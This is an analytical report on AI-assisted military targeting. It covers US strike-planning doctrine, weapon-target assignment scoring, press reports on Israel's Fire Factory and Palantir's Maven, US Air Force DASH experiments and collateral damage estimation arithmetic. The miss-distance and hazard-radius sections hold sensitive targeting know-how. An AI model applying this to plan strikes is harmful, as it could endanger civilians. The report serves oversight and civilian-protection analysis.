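# Munition choice, strike timing and commander oversight in AI-assisted targeting

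## How a strike is planned and where software gives advice

Targeting is the staff work by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and check the result. In one step, called weaponeering, staff choose the type and number of weapons, the fuze (the device that sets off the explosive, on impact or after a delay) and the aimpoint needed to produce the desired effect on a target. Alongside this, they prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the risk to civilians and civilian objects near the target. Computers have long helped with these calculations. More recently, some armed forces have begun to use software that also proposes and ranks targets, suggests a weapon and signals when to strike, while a commander approves its output.

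The United States has published an unusually detailed account of how it plans strikes. The 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* sets out a cycle of six phases. The Joint Chiefs have since replaced that edition, and readers need a military access card to view current publications online, according to the Joint Chiefs' publications chart, *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025). The new edition appears to keep the cycle, since the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) covers the same six phases.

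### One headquarters, six phases

Suppose an enemy brigade directs its troops from the top floor of a three-storey former post office in a town. A clinic stands across a side street, and families live in the flats behind. The town is invented, but the steps below follow the 2018 doctrine.

In phase 1 the joint force commander, who is in charge of all the services' forces in the operation, states what the campaign should achieve and gives subordinates guidance. This guidance covers priorities among targets, the criteria for identifying them, the actions that subordinates may take and any power to approve targets that the commander delegates. The student guide of the Joint Targeting School (2017) adds limits on the use of munitions and a no-strike list of places that the law or the commander's orders protect, such as hospitals and schools. The clinic belongs on that list. The commander's wording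 of the objective already affects the choice of weapon, because silencing the brigade's staff for three days is a much smaller task than destroying the building.

Intelligence analysts do most of the work in phase 2, target development. They work out how the brigade's command system functions and what the post office contributes to it, because a target's importance depends on its role in a larger system. They keep their findings in an electronic folder and select aimpoints, whose coordinates a certified analyst measures in three dimensions. If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misjudged what a building is, he or she can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target. This check is optional, and the agencies' answer does not bind the commander. Validation is compulsory. A board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement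 (orders on when forces may use force). The post office then goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if a condition applies to it, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

In phase 3, capabilities analysis, the weaponeer works out what would stop the important parts of the headquarters from functioning and runs models to predict what a given weapon would do. The inputs are the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage the commander wants, and delivery conditions such as altitude, range and the angle at which the weapon falls. The output is either the expected effect of one weapon or the number of weapons needed. For the post office, the options might include a single bomb that bursts on the top floor or several larger bombs that bring down the whole building. Either would put the headquarters out of action, but the risks to people in the clinic would be very different.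 The weaponeer must also rule out any option the force isn't authorized to use in that location.

Part of choosing a munition is deciding between guided and unguided ones. A guided munition is a bomb, missile or shell that steers itself towards its aimpoint, for example by satellite navigation or by following a laser spot that somebody holds on the target. An unguided munition cannot correct its path after release, so wind and small release errors affect where it lands, and planners have to expect impacts to scatter around a middle point. Guidance reduces this scatter but does not correct other errors, so a guided bomb given the wrong coordinates will fly accurately to them. Its blast also carries as far as that of an unguided bomb with the same warhead.

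A damage-estimate analyst then forecasts the harm that each option could do to the clinic and the flats. The Joint Chiefs of Staff normally expect the analyst to be trained and certified for the task. The doctrine includes a caution that an estimate made for one weapon under one set of conditions might not apply to another, since fairly small changes in the plan can alter the expected effect. It also bars anyone from deciding whether to strike, or whether to refer the decision to a higher authority, on a casualty figure alone. If the expected damage exceeds criteria set for the theatre, the case goes to the secretary of defence or the president.

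In phase 4 the commander decides. The staff's file on the post office should contain the target data, several weaponeering solutions, a damage estimate for each type of weapon and the calculated probability that the weapon arrives. Two details of this phase matter for oversight. First, the staff rank the solutions by effectiveness, so the top option is the most effective against the headquarters but not necessarily the least harmful to the clinic. Second, the joint force commander formally approves, rejects or changes a prioritised list of targets, normally with a briefing that summarises the plan. The choice of bomb and fuze for a single building may be several levels of detail below that summary. Throughout, the staff judge advocate, the command's legal adviser, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement but does not make the decision.

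In phase 5, planners in the unit that will fly the mission turn the order into a detailed plan. They sometimes have newer data on their weapons than the headquarters staff, who match weapons to targets using nominal performance figures. Before attacking, the force must confirm that it has identified the intended target, that the location is correct and that hitting the target still serves the objective. The brigade may have left the post office, or the clinic may have moved patients into the ground floor. In phase 6, analysts assess the damage to the target, the munition's performance and the collateral damage, and recommend whether to attack again.

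### Strikes at short notice

In the doctrine's terms, the post office is a planned target. Staff knew of it in advance and could take it through every phase before setting a time for the attack. With a planned target, they can also prepare the attack and leave the time open until the target appears where they expect it. The other category is the target of opportunity, which the staff did not expect or did not select for the current cycle. Suppose a drone crew sees the brigade's commander enter a house two streets from the post office, and he will probably leave within the hour. Nobody has opened a folder on the house or counted the people who live in it.

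For such cases US forces use a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means to confirm the target's identity and exact position. In the fourth step, staff do nearly all the work that was spread over phases 2 to 4 for the post office. They validate the target against the law and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon, estimate the collateral damage and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standards of diligence as in a planned strike, but accept that staff may describe the target in less detail. They also accept that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the whole sequence with a much shorter approval process.

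Their remedy for haste is to make as many decisions as possible beforehand, including how much risk to civilians the commander will accept for each kind of target. This is sensible, but applying a standing decision about risk still requires an estimate of the risk at the particular house, which is what the staff have least time to make. Software meant to give an answer in seconds is therefore most attractive when people have the least time to check it.

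### Where software gives advice

A decision-support system is software that advises a human decision-maker but does not itself release a weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees written by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from large datasets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes systems that describe (filtering and flagging information), systems that predict (forecasting troop movements, for instance) and systems that recommend (nominating a target or a course of action). One product may do all three.

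An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets after activation without further human action. Whether a system is autonomous can depend on a setting. Operators of the US Patriot air-defence missile can keep the decision to fire or switch to a mode in which the system engages on its own. In practice, the two classes differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for decision support must therefore concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

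They use a simpler four-phase cycle, condensed from several countries' doctrine. The table matches the uses they describe only approximately to the six US phases.

| US phase | What software can advise on | State of the evidence in Blanchard and Bruun |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | War-gaming that may shape the commander's goals | Direct support more an aspiration than a practice |
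| 2. Target development | Finding targets, by matching a person's habits to those of known suspects; ranking them | Reports of systems already in use |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Matching a munition to a target; mapping infrastructure for the damage estimate | One US start-up's advertisement for the first; commentators' suggestions for the second |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | Which weapons are available and suitable, and so what a schedule can include | A possible use, with no reported case |
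| 5. Planning and execution | Tracking a target; alerting staff when it reaches a given place, which bears on the hour of attack | A reported case of location alerts in Israel's forces |
| 6. Assessment | Judging the damage after the strike | A possible use, with press reports on damage-detection tools |

The public evidence is strongest for software that finds and ranks targets. It is much weaker for software that matches weapons to targets, since an advertisement shows only that a company hoped to sell the service. The evidence is also changing quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how people respond to machine advice, describes most military decision-support systems that use AI as still in research and development. It also cites reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used targeting software extensively in the war against Iran,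 and that senior commanders got information for decisions in minutes instead of hours or days.

Advice early in the cycle also limits what people consider later. If software ranks the post office first out of two hundred candidates, the analysts will study the post office and may never examine the radio mast, which would have served the same purpose and has nobody living nearby. Early errors also affect later decisions, even when everyone handles the figures they receive carefully. If software wrongly shows the flats as empty, the damage estimate will be too low, which changes how the options compare and leads the commander to weigh an understated risk.

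Training may lag behind these tools, although the evidence is slight. The Joint Targeting School runs a ten-day course for staff officers, with one hour-long lesson each on weaponeering, damage estimation and the law of war. No lesson title in the August 2026 syllabus mentions AI. The course is an introduction for operational-level staff, and specialists may learn about the software elsewhere.

### A lawful target and a bad recommendation

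Three rules of the law of war apply to every strike. Distinction requires attackers to attack only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of feasible precautions requires attackers to do what is practicable to verify the target, and to choose means and methods of attack that avoid or reduce harm to civilians.

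Under these rules, a strike on a valid target can still be unlawful. The validation board in phase 2 can settle distinction for the post office, which is a military objective because it houses a brigade staff. But nobody has chosen a weapon at that stage, so nobody can yet say how much harm the attack would do. That depends on the bomb, the fuze and the number of people in the clinic and the flats at the moment of impact. The law may therefore permit only one of two attacks on the same target, such as a large bomb at ten in the morning and a small one at three at night.

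The usual reassurance is that a human approves the strike, and some designers build this in. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, proposes that every recommendation that could affect operations or weapons pass through a human-approval gate, with a justification that the officer can trace back to the data. The justification seems more useful than the gate because it gives the officer something to check, while the gate alone only ensures that somebody signs.

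Having the human and the software assess proportionality together also helps little if neither has good information. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulated planning cell in which an operator and a software agent make this judgment jointly. They reach a lawful balance at first, but it is fragile when they are highly uncertain about the surroundings. The simulation addresses the right difficulty, but its result depends on values that the modellers assigned to qualities such as expertise, so it is weak evidence about real headquarters.

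The person signing off on a strike can correct a bad recommendation only if they can see that it is bad. In the post office case, they would need to know that a smaller bomb was on the list, or that the count of people in the flats was three weeks old, and have the time and standing to send the plan back. A commander who sees only a confirmed headquarters, a recommended weapon and a low damage estimate can in good faith approve a strike with the wrong bomb at the wrong hour.

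## How software recommends weapons and strike schedules

A program needs a numerical score to rank the weapons available for a target, and anything the score leaves out does not affect the ranking. The best-studied way to build such a score is the weapon-target assignment problem, which operations researchers have worked on since the 1950s. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published the formulas in their wartime tools, so the textbook problem may differ a good deal from what those tools do. But it is simple enough to show where civilian harm would have to enter the score.

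### The assignment problem

Suppose a force has a list of targets, several types of weapon and a limited stock of each. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard version. Staff assign each target $j$ a value $V_j$ and estimate $p_{ij}$, the probability that one weapon of type $i$ destroys target $j$. The program then chooses $x_{ij}$, the number of weapons of type $i$ to send against target $j$, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

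$$\sum_j V_j \prod_i (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

The product is the chance that a target survives all the weapons sent against it. The sum is therefore the expected total value of the surviving targets. The only required limit is that the plan can't use more weapons than the force has.

If a target is worth 100 and an unguided bomb has a 0.7 chance of destroying it, one bomb leaves an expected value of 30 standing, two leave 9 and three leave 2.7. The third bomb reduces the expected value by only 6.3, so the program will assign it to another target if it can achieve a larger reduction there. These figures are correct only if the bombs succeed or fail independently. If two bombs are aimed at the same wrong coordinates, both will miss, and the calculated 0.91 chance of destroying the target will be far too high.

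*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) adds the cost of the weapons to this basic version, either as an extra term in the sum or as a budget that the plan must not exceed. It also lets staff require a minimum chance of destruction for particular targets, since a plan with a good total can still leave a vital target with a poor chance of being destroyed.

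The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method sure to solve every large case quickly. Even so, Ahuja and colleagues, using 2003 computers, found the best answer for cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and came close to it for 200 of each within a few seconds. This step was already fast then, so newer software could plausibly save more time on the inputs, by reading orders, tracking which aircraft are free and looking up what each weapon can do.

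### Adding civilian harm

The formula has no term for civilians. If a clinic opens next to a target, the target's value and the chance of destroying it stay the same, so the program recommends the same bomb.

In this invented example, there are two ways to attack a target. One guided bomb costs 5 units, destroys the target with probability 0.9 and carries an expected civilian harm of 1. Two unguided bombs together cost 2 units, destroy it with probability 0.91 and carry an expected civilian harm of 4. The table shows which option a program would recommend under different scoring rules. In every row but the first, staff require at least a 0.9 chance of destruction. Both options meet that requirement, and exceeding it doesn't improve an option's score.

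| What the program minimises | One guided bomb | Two unguided bombs | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target survives | 0.10 | 0.09 | Unguided |
| Cost | 5 | 2 | Unguided |
| Cost plus harm, with a unit of harm counted as half a unit of cost | 5.5 | 4 | Unguided |
| Cost plus harm, with a unit of harm counted as one unit of cost | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Cost plus harm, with a unit of harm counted as two units of cost | 7 | 10 | Guided |

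The recommendation changes only when one unit of harm weighs more than one unit of cost. Including harm in the score is not enough by itself, as the third row shows. If the program also credits the unguided pair's slightly higher chance of destroying the target, the weight on harm has to be higher still. For a target worth 300 units, it would have to exceed two. The more highly staff value a target, the more weight civilian harm needs to change the recommended weapon.

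Someone has to choose how much weight the software gives to civilian harm relative to the price of a bomb, and that choice is uncomfortable to write down. The law's proportionality rule doesn't set a rate for trading one against the other. But a developer who leaves harm out has in effect set its weight at zero, possibly without anyone noticing that there was a decision to make.

The alternative is to treat harm as a limit. With a limit of 3, the program discards the unguided pair however cheap it is. With a limit of 5, both options pass and the program picks the cheaper one, because differences in harm below the limit don't affect its choice. Over ten such targets, the force would save 30 units of cost and cause 30 more units of expected harm, even though every strike stayed within the limit. A limit alone therefore can't replace the precautions rule.

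Harm also matters when staff assign scarce weapons to targets. A force might have one guided bomb and two unguided ones left for two targets of equal value: the post office from the previous section, which is beside a clinic, and a bunker in open desert. The guided bomb has a 0.9 chance of destroying either target. The unguided pair has a 0.91 chance against the post office but only 0.6 against the bunker. The standard formula assigns the guided bomb to the bunker and the unguided pair to the post office, because this destroys 1.81 targets on average, compared with 1.5 for the reverse. A planner who knew about the clinic might well choose the reverse to reduce the risk to it.

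*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a paper on an assignment method for groups of cooperating machines, claims in its introduction that advanced algorithms minimise collateral damage through better allocation and greater precision. A better plan can reduce civilian harm, for instance by using fewer bombs, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics. The introduction lists objectives from earlier work, including target survival, protection of one's own assets and the cost of weapons, but none of them is civilian harm. A test problem in *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) has two objectives, target survival and the number of weapons used.

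Much of this work, such as Norkin's on defending infrastructure against air attack, is about shooting down incoming missiles and drones. Leaving out harm near the target is easier to justify in air defence than in the bombing of a town, although falling debris can still cause harm. The danger is that a developer reuses a score designed for air defence to choose bombs.

### From a weapon to a schedule

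Scheduling requires the same kind of calculation with more options. Norkin gives weapons and targets positions, so the chance of destruction depends on where each of them is. A planner can treat time in the same way, making "a guided bomb from this aircraft at 3 a.m." and "the same bomb at 10 a.m." separate options, each with its own probability of destruction and its own fuel and crew requirements. The program then searches for a set of options in which no aircraft has to be in two places at once.

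A program can take civilian harm into account when it schedules a strike only if it estimates that harm for different times. If it holds a single figure for each target, it will choose the hour based on when aircraft are free and the target is vulnerable, even if the flats are full at that hour and half empty at another.

Ahuja and colleagues also distinguish a static version of the problem, in which all weapons go at once, from a dynamic one, in which the force sees the result of one attack before planning the next. In the invented example, suppose each unguided bomb has a 0.7 chance of success and contributes half of the expected harm. If the force drops the second bomb only after seeing the first fail, its overall chance of success is still 0.91, but it uses 1.3 bombs on average and the expected harm falls from 4 to 2.6. This schedule takes longer, because somebody has to assess the damage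 and an aircraft has to wait or return, so a program that scores schedules only on speed would not choose it.

### Fire Factory and the Maven Smart System

Blanchard and Bruun's example of software that matches munitions to targets was a start-up's advertisement. Press reports give more information about two systems in military use, but little about how either one ranks its options.

Israel's military uses Fire Factory after staff have approved the targets. According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), the software uses data on those targets to calculate munition loads, set priorities, assign thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. The Defense Post, summarising the Bloomberg report, wrote that drawing up a plan takes a few minutes. Other software proposes targets, as Lavender did with people in Gaza.

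The account of Fire Factory rests on what Israeli officials told a reporter before the war in Gaza began. The military would not comment on specific operations. In its version of the story, The Japan Times (2023) quoted an official as saying that human operators vet and approve each target and raid plan. It also noted that no international or state-level regulation covered the technology. Supporters argued that such systems could reduce casualties. Whether Fire Factory does so depends on whether its calculation weighs harm against other factors or sets a limit on it, and the reports do not cover this.

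More is public about the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project, described it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* as a kind of Google Earth for war. Users see a map with dots, each linked to information such as coordinates, elevation and whether the object is friendly or hostile. She says AI helps users search the data and select targets, then pairs a target with the weapon the US considers most appropriate. The system has more than 25,000 user accounts across all US combatant commands.

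Military Times similarly reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages (the set of aircraft and weapons for an attack) almost in real time. The outlet also reports that the system uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. It names no official as the source for Claude's role.

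If that report is right, the language model supplies something close to the target values $V_j$. Those values determine which targets get the scarce weapons and, if harm is part of the score, how much harm it takes to change the recommendation. The drafted justification can't settle proportionality, because it is written at the ranking stage, before anyone has chosen the weapon and the time of the strike.

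These claims come from sources with different interests. The claims about pairing targets with weapons and using Claude come from press reports. The best evidence of the Pentagon's own position is a memo, reported by Reuters and summarised by Military Times, in which the deputy secretary of defence made Maven a program of record (an established programme with regular funding) and pushed all branches to adopt it. The memo shows commitment to the system but not that its recommendations are good. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures are old for this technology, and they measure recognition, not the choice of weapon.

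The boldest claim comes from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the vendor, Palantir. In an interview that Democracy Now! replayed, he said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In the war with Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, each target took less than a thousandth of the labour. Sankar was promoting his company's product and cited no study. Even if he is right, the figures measure output, and the drop in labour could mean either that the software removed drudgery or that people checked less.

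### What the DASH experiments measured

The most detailed public tests of weapon recommendation come from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*, and the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without increasing mistakes.

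The second round, DASH-2, in July 2025, bears most directly on the choice of weapon. Its task was to "match effectors". *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley's official Air Force account, defines this as determining the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. This is coarser than weaponeering, since the choice was among systems such as aircraft, ships' missiles and cyber tools, and the published accounts do not mention fuzes or aimpoints.

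DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes how six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software for the wargame. The teams first watched battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, solve problems without help. They then wrote tools, tested them in 45-minute simulations and revised them with the battle managers beside them. When an order came in, the software produced a ranked list of weapon systems, often with reasons for the ranking.

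All accounts agree that the machines were much faster, but they differ on how much. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said recommendations came sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was 400 times as many plans per unit of time. One airman said the unaided process took about ten minutes. The lower multiple may include the time people took to choose from the list, but nobody has published the timings needed to check this.

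The number of options these tools generate may matter more than how quickly they generate them. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading all of one tool's solutions in an hour would leave less than 0.6 seconds for each. In practice people will look at the top of the list, so the ranking rule largely determines which option they choose.

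The official claim was that the software's accuracy was "on par" with human performance, but in September 2025 General Claude told reporters that some of the plans were not completely viable. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports his example of software that proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, although cloud can block the heat signal they follow. He told Breaking Defense that the errors were subtle and blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in all the checks.

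A tool with the same error rate as human planners is as reliable as they are per option, but if it generates thirty times as many options, it also generates thirty times as many bad ones. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and Henley reports that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. In a batch of 6,000 solutions, that would cut the number of bad plans from about 1,800 to fewer than 600. The fix was evidently easy once someone had found the fault, which is encouraging, but that one omission had made about a fifth of the output invalid.

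Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that in DASH-3, in September 2025, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans by human crews from the US, Canada and Britain. The tools took less than a minute and the crews about 19 minutes.

The 70 and 97 percent figures come from different tasks, so they do not show progress at choosing weapons. In DASH-3 the crews and the software drew up whole courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft, for problems that ranged from an airstrike to the protection of a drifting Navy ship. The 97 percent is the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not published the scores of the rest. Henley also does not define "viable and tactically valid".

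Ohlund gave several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of real weapons data, which were unfamiliar to people used to the classified systems. The winning company had put a lot of human effort into cleaning the spreadsheets and rewriting the briefing documents so that its software could use them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

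Despite these conditions, the software's advantage could well carry over to a real war. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people under pressure forgot parts of it while the best software did not. Staff in a real war are also tired, hurried and sometimes out of their depth. How much the advantage would shrink with experienced crews, familiar problems and messy data is unknown.

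The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced effects such as closed airfields manually. The exercise therefore provides little evidence on whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake that General Claude described after DASH-2.

### Later rounds and the missing score for civilian harm

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. According to Henley in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one tool recommended an action against a target, the next ranked the means of carrying it out, and the last added supporting aircraft and other help. A captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed and that early trends in speed resembled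 those of previous rounds. Neither article includes an accuracy figure.

Accuracy matters more in a chain of tools than in a single tool because errors accumulate. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time. Information can also be lost between tools. If the first tool detects a clinic beside the target but passes on only the target and the action to take, the next tool ranks weapons without accounting for the clinic.

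In the most recent round, in July 2026, the tools again recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action, according to Henley's U.S. Air Force article *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The rules of engagement in the scenario changed while the crews were working, and software showed teams live measures of how the process was going. The article gives no figures for the accuracy of the recommendations.

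None of the published scores from DASH-2, DASH-3, MASH or the July 2026 round measures expected civilian harm. DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the dozens of things battle managers weigh when choosing a weapon. Ohlund's list of what the DASH-3 tools considered includes "risk", but doesn't specify whether to aircrew, the mission or civilians. Evaluators may also have rejected plans that endangered civilians and recorded them as tactically invalid, but outsiders can't tell from the published numbers. A tool could score 97 percent while always recommending whichever of two workable weapons was more harmful to civilians.

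This kind of omission is harder to catch than the choice of an infrared weapon in cloud. That plan would have failed to destroy its target, and a battle manager who knew the weapon could see why. If a program doesn't account for the families behind the post office, its plan can still destroy the headquarters on time and at low cost, and nothing will look wrong unless someone has separately estimated the harm.

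*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) shows that such measurement is possible, at least in simulation. It is a benchmark of the targeting decisions that language models make in simulated conflicts, and it measures how often a model picks civilian targets, how often it picks targets with both civilian and military uses, and how many non-combatants die. The benchmark isn't meant to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave, so its scores can't replace a test of Maven or the DASH tools. An Air Force test could use a simpler measure. For each problem, evaluators would record the expected harm of the top-ranked option and that of the least harmful option that still met the commander's requirement (4 and 1 in the invented example).

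## Choosing between guided and unguided munitions

To compare the civilian harm that two bombs might cause, a reviewer needs to know how far each may land from its aimpoint and how far its blast and fragments carry from there. The reviewer can do the arithmetic by hand and catch some bad recommendations that look fine in a summary. The weapon figures in this section are invented because the US military keeps its real tables of weapon effects on a classified network.

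### How far a bomb misses

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aimpoint within which planners expect half of the weapons to land. CEP alone gives little information about the risk to a house down the street because it does not specify how far away the other half will land.

A standard assumption fills the gap. If bombs scatter evenly in all directions, and their errors follow a bell curve centred on the aimpoint, the chance that one lands farther than $r$ from the aimpoint is

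$$P(\text{miss} > r) = 2^{-(r/\text{CEP})^2}$$

At a distance equal to the CEP, this gives 1 in 2, as the definition requires. At twice the CEP it gives 1 in 16, and at three times the CEP 1 in 512.

An unguided bomb with a CEP of 30 m has an even chance of landing more than 30 m from its aimpoint. For a guided bomb with a CEP of 5 m, that distance is six times the CEP, and the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 69 billion. No real weapon is that reliable, because the formula covers only bombs whose guidance works. When it gives a chance this small, nearly all the risk comes from guidance failures. If guidance fails on 2 percent of drops and a failed bomb almost always lands more than 30 m away, the true chance is nearly 2 percent, over a billion times the formula's answer. A planning file that gives a guided bomb's CEP without its failure rate therefore omits most of the risk to anyone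 at that distance.

The chance of a wide miss also rises with the number of bombs dropped. One unguided bomb with a CEP of 30 m has a 6 percent chance of landing more than 60 m from its aim point. If an aircraft drops ten, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lands that far away is about 48 percent.

Real scatter is also less even than the formula assumes. Unguided bombs mostly miss long or short rather than to the side, so a clinic ahead of the aimpoint on the aircraft's line of flight is in more danger than one the same distance to the left or right.

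### From miss distance to hazard area

A bomb can also miss because the coordinates are wrong. The US method for collateral damage estimates, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out, combines the two errors. It uses radii that hold 90 percent of cases instead of half. Under the formula above, a 90 percent radius is about 1.8 times the CEP, so the guided bomb's delivery error is 9 m and the unguided bomb's is 55 m. The coordinate error is the radius that contains the target's true position 90 percent of the time. The total error is the square root of the summed squares:

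$$\text{total error} = \sqrt{\text{delivery error}^2 + \text{coordinate error}^2}$$

Because the errors are squared, the larger one contributes disproportionately to the total. With a coordinate error of 12 m, the guided bomb's total error is 15 m and the unguided bomb's is about 56 m. Better coordinates would barely reduce the unguided bomb's error but would help the guided bomb, where coordinate error accounts for more than half of the sum of squares.

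The analyst then adds the effects radius, the distance out to which the warhead is dangerous. The sum is the radius of the hazard area, the zone around the aimpoint where the risk to civilians or buildings exceeds a set threshold. The table applies this to a house 70 m from the aimpoint, with all distances in metres.

| Invented case | Delivery error | Coordinate error | Total error | Effects radius | Hazard radius | House at 70 m |
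|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided bomb | 9 | 12 | 15 | 40 | 55 | Outside |
| Unguided bomb, same warhead | 55 | 12 | 56 | 40 | 96 | Inside |
| Guided bomb, poor coordinates | 9 | 40 | 41 | 40 | 81 | Inside |
| Guided bomb, larger warhead | 9 | 12 | 15 | 60 | 75 | Inside |
| Unguided bomb, small warhead | 55 | 12 | 56 | 10 | 66 | Outside |

With the same warhead and good coordinates, guidance cuts the hazard area to about a third. That advantage disappears if the coordinates are poor. With a 40 m effects radius, the guided bomb passes the test only if the coordinate error is below about 29 m.

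Whether the house is inside or outside is a screening result, not a forecast of harm. Most of the unguided bomb's large misses go in other directions, so its chance of landing within 40 m of the house is only about 8 percent. The guided bomb's chance is below 1 in 10,000 as long as its guidance works. An 8 percent chance of endangering a family is still high if a guided bomb is available that would nearly eliminate it.

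### The five levels of a US estimate

Analysts apply this test at up to five levels of detail. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area and look for civilians or civilian property inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can normally stop. Otherwise it is "high" and they go to the next level, which usually means accepting more restrictions on the weapon. The Joint Chiefs have since issued another edition, 3160.01C, but it is classified, according to Defense Daily, so the details below may have changed.

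| Level | Question | Threshold | What a low estimate permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is anything civilian within reach of any conventional US weapon? | Under a 10 percent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing outdoors | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Is anything civilian within reach of the guided munitions with the largest hazard radius? | Same | Guided munitions of the type assessed |
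| 3 | Is anything civilian within reach of this warhead with this fuze? | Same | That warhead, under stated conditions |
| 4 | Would blast damage nearby buildings, given how they are built? | Under 1 percent structural damage | That warhead, normally bursting underground or inside the target |
| 5 | How many civilians would the attack kill or injure? | No more than the casualty threshold | The weapon and fuze already analysed, sometimes only at certain hours |

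Level 1 involves the most work. Before drawing anything, the analyst confirms that the target has been positively identified (there is reasonable confirmation that it is the intended military target) and that it is valid under the rules of engagement. The analyst then records every nearby building, however small, that people could live in, along with hazards such as chemical plants. A target that also serves civilians goes to level 5 whatever its surroundings. If the images are 90 days old or more, the analyst must present the added risk to the commander.

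Suppose the clinic in the invented town is 15 m from the post office. A bomb with a 40 m effects radius would fail levels 1 to 3, however accurate its guidance, so the decision depends on level 4. Up to level 3, the test is whether fragments or debris would seriously wound a person standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform. At level 4, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors and tests for damage to the buildings they are in. The hazard area shrinks partly because the bomb bursts inside the target and partly because the test no longer covers passers-by in the street. Known outdoor gathering places, such as markets, still count, and if one is inside the level 3 hazard area, the case goes to level 5.

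The level 4 threshold is also loosely worded. The Joint Chiefs describe it in one passage as less than 1 percent damage to a structure, and in others as less than a 1 percent probability of damage. A strike with a 5 percent chance of destroying a tenth of a building has an expected damage of 0.5 percent, so it would meet a 1 percent limit on expected damage but fail a 1 percent limit on the probability of damage.

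At level 5 the analyst estimates casualties for each affected building:

$$\text{casualties} = \frac{\text{affected floor area in square feet}}{1000} \times \text{people per 1,000 square feet} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

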